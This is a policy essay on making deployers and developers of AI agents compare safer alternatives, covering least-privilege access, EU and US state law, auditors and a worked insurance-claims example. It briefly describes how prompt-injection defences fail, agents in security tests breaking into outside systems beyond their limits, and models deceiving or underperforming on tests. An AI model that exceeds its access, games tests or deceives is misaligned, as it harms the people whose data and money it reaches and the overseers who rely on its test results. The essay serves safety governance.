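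The defence fails when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in about one in six test cases. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill can pay the wrong person. The defence also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. Newer models will produce different success rates, but a better model would not remove these two weaknesses, because they come from the tasks. Attackers who know about the defence would also concentrate on the tools that remain, so it may work less well in practice than it did in the tests.

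*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tested a stricter design on the same tasks. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. A separate program tracks the source of each piece of data and checks it before an action. This system completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee against certain kinds of attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

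If the insurer lost the same seven percentage points, 700 more claims a month would go to clerks. At 15 minutes each, they would take 175 hours, slightly more than one full-time clerk's work. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the insurer's claims differ from the test's tasks. Still, an estimate like this makes the feasibility clause easier to apply, because an insurer that rejects the stricter design could be asked to show that one clerk's salary is too much to pay for protecting 120,000 customers' files.

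### Limits that exist only on paper

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents undergoing security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic said it had misconfigured its tests. In both cases, the companies' systems enforced a different boundary from the one staff intended.

These cases are weak evidence about how often an insurer's agent would stray, because the developers had given their agents hacking tasks. But both companies have far more expertise than an ordinary deployer, and their limits still failed. A deployer should therefore test its own limits, for example by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open a file unrelated to the current claim. The test takes a few minutes and is better evidence of whether the limits work than a policy document.

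The cases also favour removing access over relying on permission checks. A model that is good at finding software flaws might find one in the check itself, so the more capable the agent, the less an insurer should rely on the check alone. In a notice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate also listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls that organisations might need. These help only if someone is watching, and an agent can copy many files before a person reacts.

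### Official guidance and binding law

The joint guidance from the five countries' agencies is the most demanding of the official documents. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times needed. It also recommends starting with little access and autonomy, then increasing both in stages.

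The agencies come close to asking for a safer-alternatives analysis. They advise organisations to consider "a full spectrum of solutions" for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent. This advice is broader than Canada's question about non-automated processes, since it includes dropping the task. But they do not ask anyone to document the comparison.

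They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the insurer's agent, because household claims can involve injuries, burglaries and money. Many firms will presumably ignore the advice, and some may then ignore the more practical parts too. A rule on how to limit access for sensitive tasks would probably do more good than one that discourages using agents for them.

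Singapore's approach is more permissive. IMDA distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions let it do (its action-space) from how much it decides for itself (its autonomy). The insurer could give two agents the same access to a claim, but make one follow a fixed sequence of steps and let the other plan its own. IMDA suggests limiting tools and outside systems at the planning stage. It also recommends limiting an agent's power to write to databases, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* adds that organisations should consider how they present approval requests to the people who decide them.

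OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, uses the term "least agency" for limiting an AI agent's autonomy as well as its access. TechRepublic describes this as granting only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. The term appears in OWASP's December 2025 list of risks for agents, but the group had already warned about "excessive agency" before then (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). Limiting autonomy as well as access is useful because an agent with few permissions can still do harm by using them in an order that nobody expected.

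NIST's work is the least advanced. Its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, has published a summary of the responses but is still collecting comments to help decide the project's scope, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Booth and colleagues expect the project to produce a practical guide with worked examples, which organisations would not have to follow.

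None of these documents is legally binding, though a court or regulator might one day use them to decide whether a firm took reasonable care. Some older laws are binding, such as Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations, by default, to collect only the personal data each purpose needs and to limit access to it in the same way. An insurer in the EU would struggle to justify giving an agent standing access to 120,000 files when the agent needs only one at a time.

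New York's cybersecurity regulation requires financial firms, including insurers, to give users only the access to customer data that their jobs require, and to review that access at least once a year. The drafters had people in mind, so a firm might argue that an AI agent is not a "user". Both laws are mainly about data, so an insurer could comply with them and still let its agent make payments of any size.

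## Deciding whether developers or deployers carry the duty

A safer-alternatives requirement for AI has to divide the work between developers and deployers. For example, an insurer can decide that its claims agent should open only one customer's file at a time, but it needs software that can enforce the limit. The supplier can write that software, but it does not know whether the insurer needs an agent at all.

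### What each side knows and controls

Developers know the most about a model's abilities because they trained and tested it. They also decide which model sizes to sell, how long to sell each version, and which permissions an agent has by default.

Deployers know the task. The insurer, for example, knows that its clerks sort 95% of claims correctly, that a misfiled injury claim does more harm than a misfiled windscreen claim, and which other systems share a network with the agent. Only the insurer can decide to use written rules instead or leave the work with its clerks, and a developer would lose a sale by recommending either.

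Often a third firm sits between the developer and the deployer. A housing association would probably buy its repair-message software from a small company that builds on a large developer's model. That company chose the model and wrote the program that opens tenants' files, but it may not know how well the model writes attack code. The housing association may not even know which model it is using. The EU AI Act treats the small company as the provider of the system and the large developer as the provider of the model, so a rule that places the duty on the "developer" leaves unclear which of them it means.

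### Four ways to allocate the duty

Suppose a supplier sells an agent to 2,000 organisations. If the duty falls on the supplier alone, it writes one analysis and an inspector reads one file. The supplier could also make a default setting safer for all 2,000 customers. But it would have to guess what each customer uses the agent for, and it could not choose a web form instead of the agent on a customer's behalf.

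Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a supplier's authorisation can cover its customers' uses if they keep to its conditions, so a small plating shop need not pay to apply for its own. Suppliers of chromium trioxide applied for this kind of authorisation, but their application failed in court after the EU chemicals agency's committees found that it did not adequately represent all the platers and products it covered. A supplier of AI agents could make the same mistake by describing every customer's use as "customer service" and citing the hardest cases to justify its most capable model for everyone.

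If the duty falls on deployers alone, each one must study both its own task, which it knows well, and a model it knows little about. At 60 hours each, the 2,000 analyses would take 120,000 hours. Deployers would spend much of that time finding out how dangerous the model is, which the supplier could do once. An authority that could review 60 analyses a year would need 33 years to review them all.

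Under a split duty, the supplier would report on each version's abilities and permissions, and each deployer would explain its choice for its own task. In an invented example where the supplier spends 1,000 hours and each of 2,000 deployers spends 15, the total would be 31,000 hours, about a quarter of the time needed if every deployer did the full analysis. The real saving would depend on how much of the analysis is the same for every customer. Each side could blame the other when something goes wrong, so the rule would have to make the supplier answer for the accuracy of its information and the deployer for its choice.

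REACH also splits the duty for substances that need no authorisation. Suppliers of larger quantities work out safe conditions for the uses they know about. A customer can ask its supplier to cover another use, and a customer that goes outside the supplier's conditions generally has to do its own assessment. An AI rule could similarly let deployers file a short form if they keep to a use and a set of permissions the developer has already analysed.

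The fourth option is to pass the duty to whoever modifies the system. The firm that creates a new hazard must then justify it, but that firm may know little about the original system. Another problem is that some of the most dangerous changes don't alter the model itself, such as when an insurer gives its agent a payment tool.

| Who has the duty | Knowledge | Power to act | Cost to small firms | Ease of inspection |
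|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Knows the model, not the task | Can change versions and defaults for everyone, but cannot choose to use no AI | Low for deployers, high for small developers | Easy, because there are few files |
| Deployer only | Knows the task, not the model | Can choose among products on sale, or use no AI | High | Hard, because there are thousands of files |
| Split | Covers both, if the information reaches the deployer | Covers both | Moderate | Easy for the developer's part, hard for the rest |
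| Passes to the modifier | Knows the change, perhaps not the original | Can undo the change | High for a small firm that adapts a system | Hard, because someone has to notice the change |

### The EU AI Act

The EU already uses the fourth option for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on all the provider's duties, including the duty to reduce risks through design first.

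That employer would need information it does not have. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out in more detail what the original provider must hand over. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider "targeted technical access", including for testing. Another amendment requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies its model, tools or components, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine.

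The handover duty has a large gap because it does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put this prohibition in its standard terms, which would leave the employer with the duties but not the documents. The employer might still rely on the requirement for a written agreement, but this may not help against a supplier that has forbidden the use.

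Responsibility is also unclear after smaller changes to a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that not everyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original, which an insurer fine-tuning a leading model on its own claims would never come near. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who has to keep a model compliant when the modification falls below that threshold. The insurer's change could still affect safety, since even a little extra training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

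Deployers that don't modify an AI system have lighter duties than its provider. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, they must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep logs, and Article 27 makes some of them assess the system's effects on people's rights. Neither article requires them to consider whether they could have bought a safer system.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is still drafting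 guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities are divided between firms.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to keep selling an old version unchanged. This could help a deployer that wants a less capable system, but the old version would lack the risk management the Act requires of new ones.

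Splitting the duty between developers and deployers could leave two authorities inspecting it. The AI Office supervises most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, while national authorities supervise other firms that deploy them. A national inspector checking why an insurer chose a developer's leading model might have to ask the AI Office whether the developer's claims about its smaller model were accurate.

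### Colorado, New York and Illinois

Colorado, the first US state to pass a broad AI law, has since replaced it. The 2024 act would have given developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), it will never take effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists impact assessments and risk-management programmes among the requirements the state dropped. The impact assessments would have been the natural place to ask about alternatives.

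The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It splits the duties between developer and deployer:

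- The developer has to describe the intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and give instructions for human review. It must also notify deployers of material updates.
- The deployer has to tell people that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against someone, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days. It also has to offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

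Under Colorado's law, a firm that deliberately changes a system's use in a way that brings the system under the law becomes a developer too. An earlier developer stops being responsible if an unrelated firm changes the system's intended use. Colorado thus combines the third and fourth options in the table.

The law would not cover most of the examples of claims and repair messages. It excludes administrative routing and customer service triage, so it probably wouldn't apply to sorting repair messages or sorting claims by department. An agent that settles claims looks closer to a covered use, but insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on their use of algorithms count as complying with this one in their insurance business.

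The rules on fault would be useful if developers and deployers shared the duty. When a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides the fault between developer and deployer according to how much each is to blame. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, except where the deployer used the system in a way that a compliant developer never intended. Without this limit on contracts, a large developer could use its standard contract to shift the whole duty onto a housing association.

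Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. One part-time employee could not check many deployers' analyses, but could read the documents of the few largest developers.

New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate large developers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents. It does not appear to require them to compare a new model with a less capable one, and it does not apply to an insurer that uses a model developed by another company.

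### Regulating the large developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that only five to ten US firms work at this level.

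One reason is that users cannot see or fix some of the dangers. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, an insurer using it has little chance of noticing and may itself be the victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might have a highly autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does know about them. The two together could be dangerous, even though separate analyses would find each acceptable.

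They also object to the burden on deployers. A Texas bill from 2025 would have required impact assessments and risk-management plans for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, credit and other services. They argue that its wording was so broad that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They say the paperwork would discourage firms from using AI and move decisions about it to senior managers.

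The social media example supports a narrower trigger more than it supports regulating developers. A requirement that applied only to systems able to make payments or open many people's files would not cover job advertisements. The other objection to regulating deployers is that they would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. A narrower trigger would not solve that, but splitting the duty could, because the developer would answer those questions.

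Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. EPA had trouble defining "new" for chemical processes. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems. Between those reports, it would also report big decisions, whether it called them a release, an update or a change in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. They also concede that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller firms, and say they have no very good answer to that. A deployer's analysis would still apply to a model from a smaller firm, because the analysis depends on what the system can do when the deployer uses it.

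The framework leaves open what the covered companies should have to do, so it could include part of a safer-alternatives duty. For example, it could require the largest developers to publish comparable test results for all the versions they sell. But a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would miss the small software company that sells the housing association its agent and decides which files the agent can open.

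### When release is too late

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues against regulating AI mainly by checking finished systems, because tests cannot yet reliably show how an advanced system will behave in use. In one experiment, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being tested and stopped reproducing until the test was over.

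If a model performs below its real ability on tests, this weakens comparisons of ability more than limits on access. An insurer that ranks two models by their scores on hacking tests could then rank them wrongly. An insurer that doesn't give the model a payment tool does not depend on the tests for that safeguard. A deployer with reason to doubt the test results should rely more on restricting access.

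Korzekwa also argues that AI can do harm before anyone releases it. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during security tests, so no deployer's analysis could have prevented the break-ins. A developer's analysis might have helped if it had covered whether a hacking test needed a working internet connection or could use simulated targets instead.

He accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful in combination with others. A developer could compare alternatives before training, because a design is easiest to change early, as chemical engineers also find. The developer could ask, for example, whether a model meant for office work needs to learn from papers on making viruses more infectious.

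A developer cannot judge how capable a model needs to be without a specific task, because nearly every ability of a general-purpose model is useful to someone. A developer that defined its purpose as building the most capable model would rule out every alternative, just as the aviation agency in the Toledo case ruled out other airports. A deployer can show that 95% accuracy is enough to sort claims, which a developer could not establish through laboratory tests. The developer should therefore analyze how hazardous each version is and whether a particular dangerous ability is worth including, and the deployer should analyze which version the task needs.

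### What developers would have to supply

Deployers can choose only from what suppliers offer. If the insurer shows that a small model is good enough but its supplier sells only an agent built on a leading model, the insurer will have identified a safer option that it cannot buy. The same happens if the supplier withdraws the small model a few months after the insurer tests it. The insurer could download an open model, which nobody can withdraw, but it would need staff to run and secure it, which a housing association probably could not afford.

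Current rules would supply only part of what a deployer needs:

| What the deployer needs | EU handover duty | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Access for its own tests | Yes | No |
| Notice of updates | Not listed | Yes, within a reasonable time |
| Test results for named dangerous abilities | Not listed | Not listed |
| A less capable version that stays on sale | No | No |
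| Permissions it can narrow | Not listed | No |

The EU column also overstates the help deployers get, because that duty benefits only a firm that has become the new provider of a high-risk system. A deployer that buys an agent and uses it as intended cannot rely on the duty.

Developers have to report the abilities of their small versions as well as their leading one, or the deployer cannot compare them. Detailed hacking results could also help an attacker choose a model. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a version scores lower than, about the same as or higher than another on each named hazard. That is enough for the insurer to rank its options. Developers would have to use the same tests for all their versions, and ideally the same ones as their competitors.

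A permanent right to an old model version would be expensive, because the developer would have to keep computers running for a shrinking number of customers. It could also make deployers less safe, because older models may be easier to trick with hidden instructions. The developer could instead give long notice and offer a replacement that scores no higher on the hazards the deployer named. Deployers also need notice before an update, but Colorado's "reasonable time" could allow notice after the model has changed.

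Restricted versions are cheaper to provide when the restriction is in the software around the model. A supplier can sell the same agent without a browser or a payment tool at little extra cost. But a developer may have to separately train a model that never learned to find software flaws, and few customers might pay for it. Regulators could reasonably require every supplier to offer versions restricted through the surrounding software, and ask developers to explain why they do not offer versions with restrictions in the model itself.

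An agent's permissions need to be limited to what its task requires. The insurer's agent, for example, should be able to open only one customer's file per claim, and its payments should be capped. Many of these limits have to be set in the insurer's own database or by its bank, so the agent's supplier cannot provide them alone. Software companies also often reserve detailed access controls for their more expensive plans, which an insurer can afford but a small housing association may not. The rule should therefore require suppliers to include basic limits in every plan.

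Small software companies have less power over the large developers they buy from, but they would need the same information to pass on to deployers. The EU's requirement for written agreements is a good model because it obliges both sides to settle the terms, so the smaller firm does not have to ask for a favour. Every contract in the chain, from the model's developer to the company that builds the agent and then to the deployer, should therefore include the duty to supply information.

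## Writing a requirement that can be enforced

Better information from suppliers would let deployers compare AI systems, but it would not make them do it. A drafter who wants to require the comparison must make about eleven choices, and a loose choice on any of them can let a firm comply without considering anything new.

### Who does the analysis, and when

A system's use, access, capability or history of incidents can trigger the duty. Use and access are better triggers than capability, as they would be for a REACH-style list, because they still apply when a supplier replaces the model. Access is easier to count than uses, since firms will argue about where each use begins. The rule has to count linked agents as one system, or firms will split systems up to stay under the limit.

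Incident history works better as a second trigger. EPA calls a past accident one of the best predictors of future ones. But at least 72% of the 662 plants that the 2024 rule singled out had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and a new AI system has no incident history. A trigger based on reported incidents also gives firms a reason not to report them, so the rule should treat an unreported incident more severely than a reported one.

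The drafter should pick a trigger that an inspector can count. The 2024 chemical rule let officials order an outside audit when "conditions" at a plant could lead to a release. EPA now proposes to drop that power, partly because nobody had defined the conditions. A trigger such as "high-risk AI" would cause the same problem unless the rule defined it.

The deployer should complete the analysis before signing a contract, because an analysis done afterwards will tend to justify the purchase, as some environmental reviews did. The deployer still needs to try the systems out, so the rule could allow trials on copies of old cases with no connection to live data. The rule should also require a new analysis before the deployer gives the system any new access and after a serious incident. New model versions are harder to handle because suppliers release them so often. A deployer that kept its test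 cases could rerun them on the new version and attach the scores to its existing analysis, which would take hours rather than weeks.

### What goes into the comparison

Unlike the federal chemical rules, an AI rule should require deployers to consider at least three options: using no AI, using a less capable system, and giving the planned system less access. Deployers would find safer alternatives more often with a longer list, but small firms would struggle to test every option. The regulator could instead let outsiders, including rival suppliers, propose one more option that the deployer must respond to.

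The regulator should also specify the hazards on which systems are compared, because a deployer that chooses its own will choose those on which its preferred system does well. The regulator could have deployers compare systems on the files and money an attacker could reach and on the supplier's ranking of its versions by dangerous abilities, and could set the priority of these measures in advance.

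A regulator could count a safer alternative as sufficient if it performs as well as the chosen system, performs as well as the staff do now, or meets a figure the regulator sets. Comparison with the chosen system always favours the most powerful system. A set figure would suit common tasks that a public laboratory has studied, but covering many of them would take years. The staff's current performance is the most practical default, with a separate standard for the most serious mistakes.

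The British "grossly disproportionate" standard seems the best fit of the feasibility tests. It is stricter than a plain cost-benefit test but, unlike a test of technical possibility, lets a small charity reject an option because of its cost. The deployer would first have to add up the harm to people from each option.

Letting people explain a refusal in free text encourages the kind of answer that Canada's employment department repeated in six places. A form could instead allow four reasons, each with its own evidence: the option fails the standard (test results), is more dangerous for a named group (figures), costs too much (a price quote), or is not sold by anyone (a list of the suppliers asked). Answers giving the fourth reason would show the regulator where suppliers are not offering restricted versions.

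### Checking and enforcing

A rule can require developers to publish the whole analysis, a summary or nothing. New Jersey's report on its plants doesn't name them, so neighbours cannot question a plant's refusal to adopt a safer option. Publishing the whole analysis would give attackers too much information. A summary of the options, the choice and the reasons for any refusal would let outsiders raise objections without revealing the system's settings.

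Requiring renewal every few years catches deployers that keep the same system while better options appear. New Jersey's five-year cycle would be far too long for AI. Two years seems reasonable for a system that has not changed, since the other triggers cover systems that have changed.

Penalties need the most careful drafting. If the only offence is failing to file, firms will file superficial analyses. If finding a safer option exposes a firm to a fine, its lawyers will advise it not to search thoroughly. A drafter can reduce this problem by reserving the largest fines for false or missing test results. A deployer that reports a safer option it cannot adopt yet could avoid a fine by filing a dated plan to switch, like the plans REACH applicants file. The regulator also needs the power to suspend a system, because a large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

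An inspector who has an hour for each file could look for these signs:

| Choice | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Several agents in one firm sit just under the threshold and pass work to each other |
| Timing | The contract or the staff training is older than the analysis |
| Options | Rejected options have no test results |
| Hazards | Every option has the same hazard figure |
| Standard | The standard equals the winner's score, or someone wrote it after the tests |
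| Feasibility | Costs appear as a total with no workings |
| Reasons for refusal | Different firms file the same paragraph |
| Reviewer | The reviewer has never sent an analysis back |
| Publication | Summaries appear after launch, or most of the text is blacked out |
| Renewal | Only the date has changed, or the logs show a model that the file does not mention |
| Penalties | Every fine is for late filing |

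### Four strengths of rule

A drafter also has to decide how much the deployer must do with the result. Four strengths are possible:

| Strength | What the deployer must do | Deployments it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | Write the comparison and keep it | A model that sorts claims by department |
| Analysis with published reasons | Also publish the options and the reasons for refusing them | A public body's model that ranks cases for staff to decide |
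| Adopt or justify | Adopt the safer option or persuade a reviewer that it is not feasible | An agent that pays claims or can open many customers' files |
| No use without permission | Wait for approval before starting | An agent that can switch parts of a power grid on and off |

Requiring only an analysis costs little but, like toxics planning, would probably do more to reveal savings than to reduce access. Publishing the reasons adds pressure only where somebody reads them, so it suits government departments, which journalists and campaigners watch, better than a small firm's internal software.

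The two stronger rules need reviewers, so the number of reviewers limits how many deployments the rules can cover. If a review takes 20 hours and a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for the work, ten reviewers can handle 750 analyses a year. If a rule required 10,000 deployers to submit analyses in its first year, those reviewers would need more than a decade to finish them. The permission list should therefore be short and limited to uses in which a single failure could hurt many people. Under adopt or justify, reviewers could examine refusals closely and check only a sample of the analyses from deployers that chose the safer option, though some of those deployers will have left a better option out of their analyses.

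### Who could review

The reviewer could be one of the regulator's own staff, someone inside the deployer, or an outside auditor. Regulators rarely have enough skilled staff, as the shortage of chemical inspectors shows. An internal reviewer knows the business but works for the person who wants the system. Three state laws from 2026 may help create a profession of outside AI auditors.

Illinois requires audits under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must have an independent third party audit them every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as covering a model's risks and the measures against them. The act also sets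 rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But it covers only companies above a $500 million threshold, as MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) explains, so it does not require audits of insurers.

California has regulated auditors without requiring any new audits. One of its two laws, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, so a consultant who wrote an insurer's alternatives analysis could not also review it. They also may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, and the public can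 report them.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company later therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The auditor's report goes to the client, and the law does not require a copy for the state. The report must list anything the auditor could not examine, which would help a regulator that asked to see the report.

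The other California law creates a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The framework is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to lay the groundwork for compulsory audits.

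Banning payment by result does not remove the main conflict of interest, because an auditor who gives bad news may not be hired again the next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

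A pollution reading is easier to check than a judgement about feasibility, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But much of an alternatives analysis consists of test scores, which a second auditor can check by rerunning the tests. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much the random assignment mattered on its own.

The American evidence from chemical plants is thinner. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after an accident. EPA says it has no quantitative data showing that such audits improve compliance more than a plant's own audits do, and it doesn't know whether there are enough qualified auditors. It has proposed either dropping the requirement or limiting it to plants with two accidents in five years. Under the second option, EPA would also collect data, which would provide some evidence, and end the requirement after ten years.

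For AI, the regulator should pick the auditor from a registry like California's, pay them from a fund supported by deployers' fees, and receive the report directly. It should also have a second auditor repeat a few reviews each year.

### A model clause

The clause below uses the third strength, adopt or justify, for systems that can act or can reach many people's files:

> 1. A deployer must not contract for or start using an AI system that can make payments or has standing access to more than 1,000 people's files until a reviewer accepts its alternatives analysis. Linked systems count as one.
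> 2. The analysis must describe the task without naming a technology, and set a performance standard before testing.
> 3. It must compare the planned system with no AI, a less capable system and the same system with less access. For each, it must report test results and the most files and money an attacker could reach.
> 4. The deployer must adopt the least hazardous option that meets the standard, unless it proves that the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.
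> 5. The regulator must appoint the reviewer and publish the options and reasons for refusal.
> 6. The deployer must repeat the analysis before adding access, after a serious incident and every two years.
> 7. The regulator may suspend a system that breaches this clause.

The clause would need to be paired with a duty on suppliers to provide test results and restricted versions. Guidance would have to define "least hazardous", including whether files or money come first. The clause's weakest point is probably the figure of 1,000 files, because any such number is arbitrary. A clinic with 900 patients may hold more sensitive files than a shop with 50,000 customers.

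### The insurer files its analysis

The clause covers the agent the insurer wants for settling household claims, because the supplier's standard setup lets it make payments and open all 120,000 customers' files. It does not cover the insurer's claims sorter, because the sorter receives one claim at a time and can only name a department.

The insurer first describes its purpose as "deploying an AI agent for household claims". It lists three options: its clerks, a set of written rules, and an agent that uses a leading model with the standard setup. The clerks settle 94% of test claims correctly, the rules 70% and the agent 96%. The insurer sets its standard at 96% and concludes that only the agent is good enough. It does not test an agent with less access, and dismisses that option as "operationally impractical".

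The reviewer sends the analysis back. Its stated purpose names a technology, which rules out the clerks before the comparison starts. The insurer wrote the standard a week after the tests and set it at the winner's score. The analysis doesn't include a less capable model. The reviewer also rejects the claim "operationally impractical" because the analysis gives no cost to support it.

In its second filing, the insurer describes the task as paying valid household claims correctly within five days, and sets the standard at 94%, the clerks' current performance. It tests a mid-sized model that can open only the file for the claim it is working on. On 2,000 new claims, this agent scores 95.5%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so it passes. It also sends clerks 700 more claims a month than the first agent would, so the insurer would need to hire one more clerk for about $60,000 a year.

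The insurer argues that this cost is grossly disproportionate. To test this, the reviewer supposes that a leak of all 120,000 files would do $50 of harm to each customer, or $6 million in total. At $60,000 a year, the clerk is worth the money if the restriction prevents one such leak every 100 years. If "grossly disproportionate" means a cost more than three times the benefit, the insurer has to show that the chance of a leak is below one in 300 a year. It cannot show this for a new kind of system that reads documents from strangers, so it has to adopt the restricted agent.

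The reviewer does accept one refusal by the insurer, which declined the safest option of removing the agent's payment tool and having clerks enter every payment by hand. In a month's trial, the clerks' mistakes cost $9,000, a rate of $108,000 a year. With a limit of $40,000 on the agent's daily payments, an attacker would need almost three days to take that much, so the insurer keeps the payment tool and the limit.

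Before the agent starts work, the reviewer logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to open an unrelated customer's file, and the system denies access. The insurer ends up with a less capable model, access to one file per claim, a cap on payments, no web browser and one more clerk. This outcome depended on two numbers, $50 and three, which the insurer could have disputed. A regulator could prevent such disputes by publishing standard values for both.

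### Liability as the alternative

American courts already consider safer alternatives in product liability cases, but only after someone gets hurt. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Texas enacted a similar test in 1993. The injured person must prove that a "safer alternative design" would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness, and that the design was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control.

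These tests contain most of the elements of a safer-alternatives analysis, including a standard of usefulness and a feasibility clause. The injured person usually has the burden of proof. In California, under a 1978 decision, the injured person can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is closer to REACH, which puts the burden of proof on the firm.

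Parents have brought such claims over AI chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide to go ahead with product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a safer design was feasible. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California over his suicide. Among other things, they asked the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

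That remedy is an add-on safeguard. The parents in such cases have little reason to argue for a less capable model, because they only need an alternative that would have protected their child. A case about Tesla's Autopilot driving system came closer to least privilege. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

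Liability has advantages over a filing duty. It costs careful firms little, needs no inspectors, and gives the injured person's experts a strong incentive to look for a better design. A good lawyer would have found the restricted agent that the insurer left out of its first filing.

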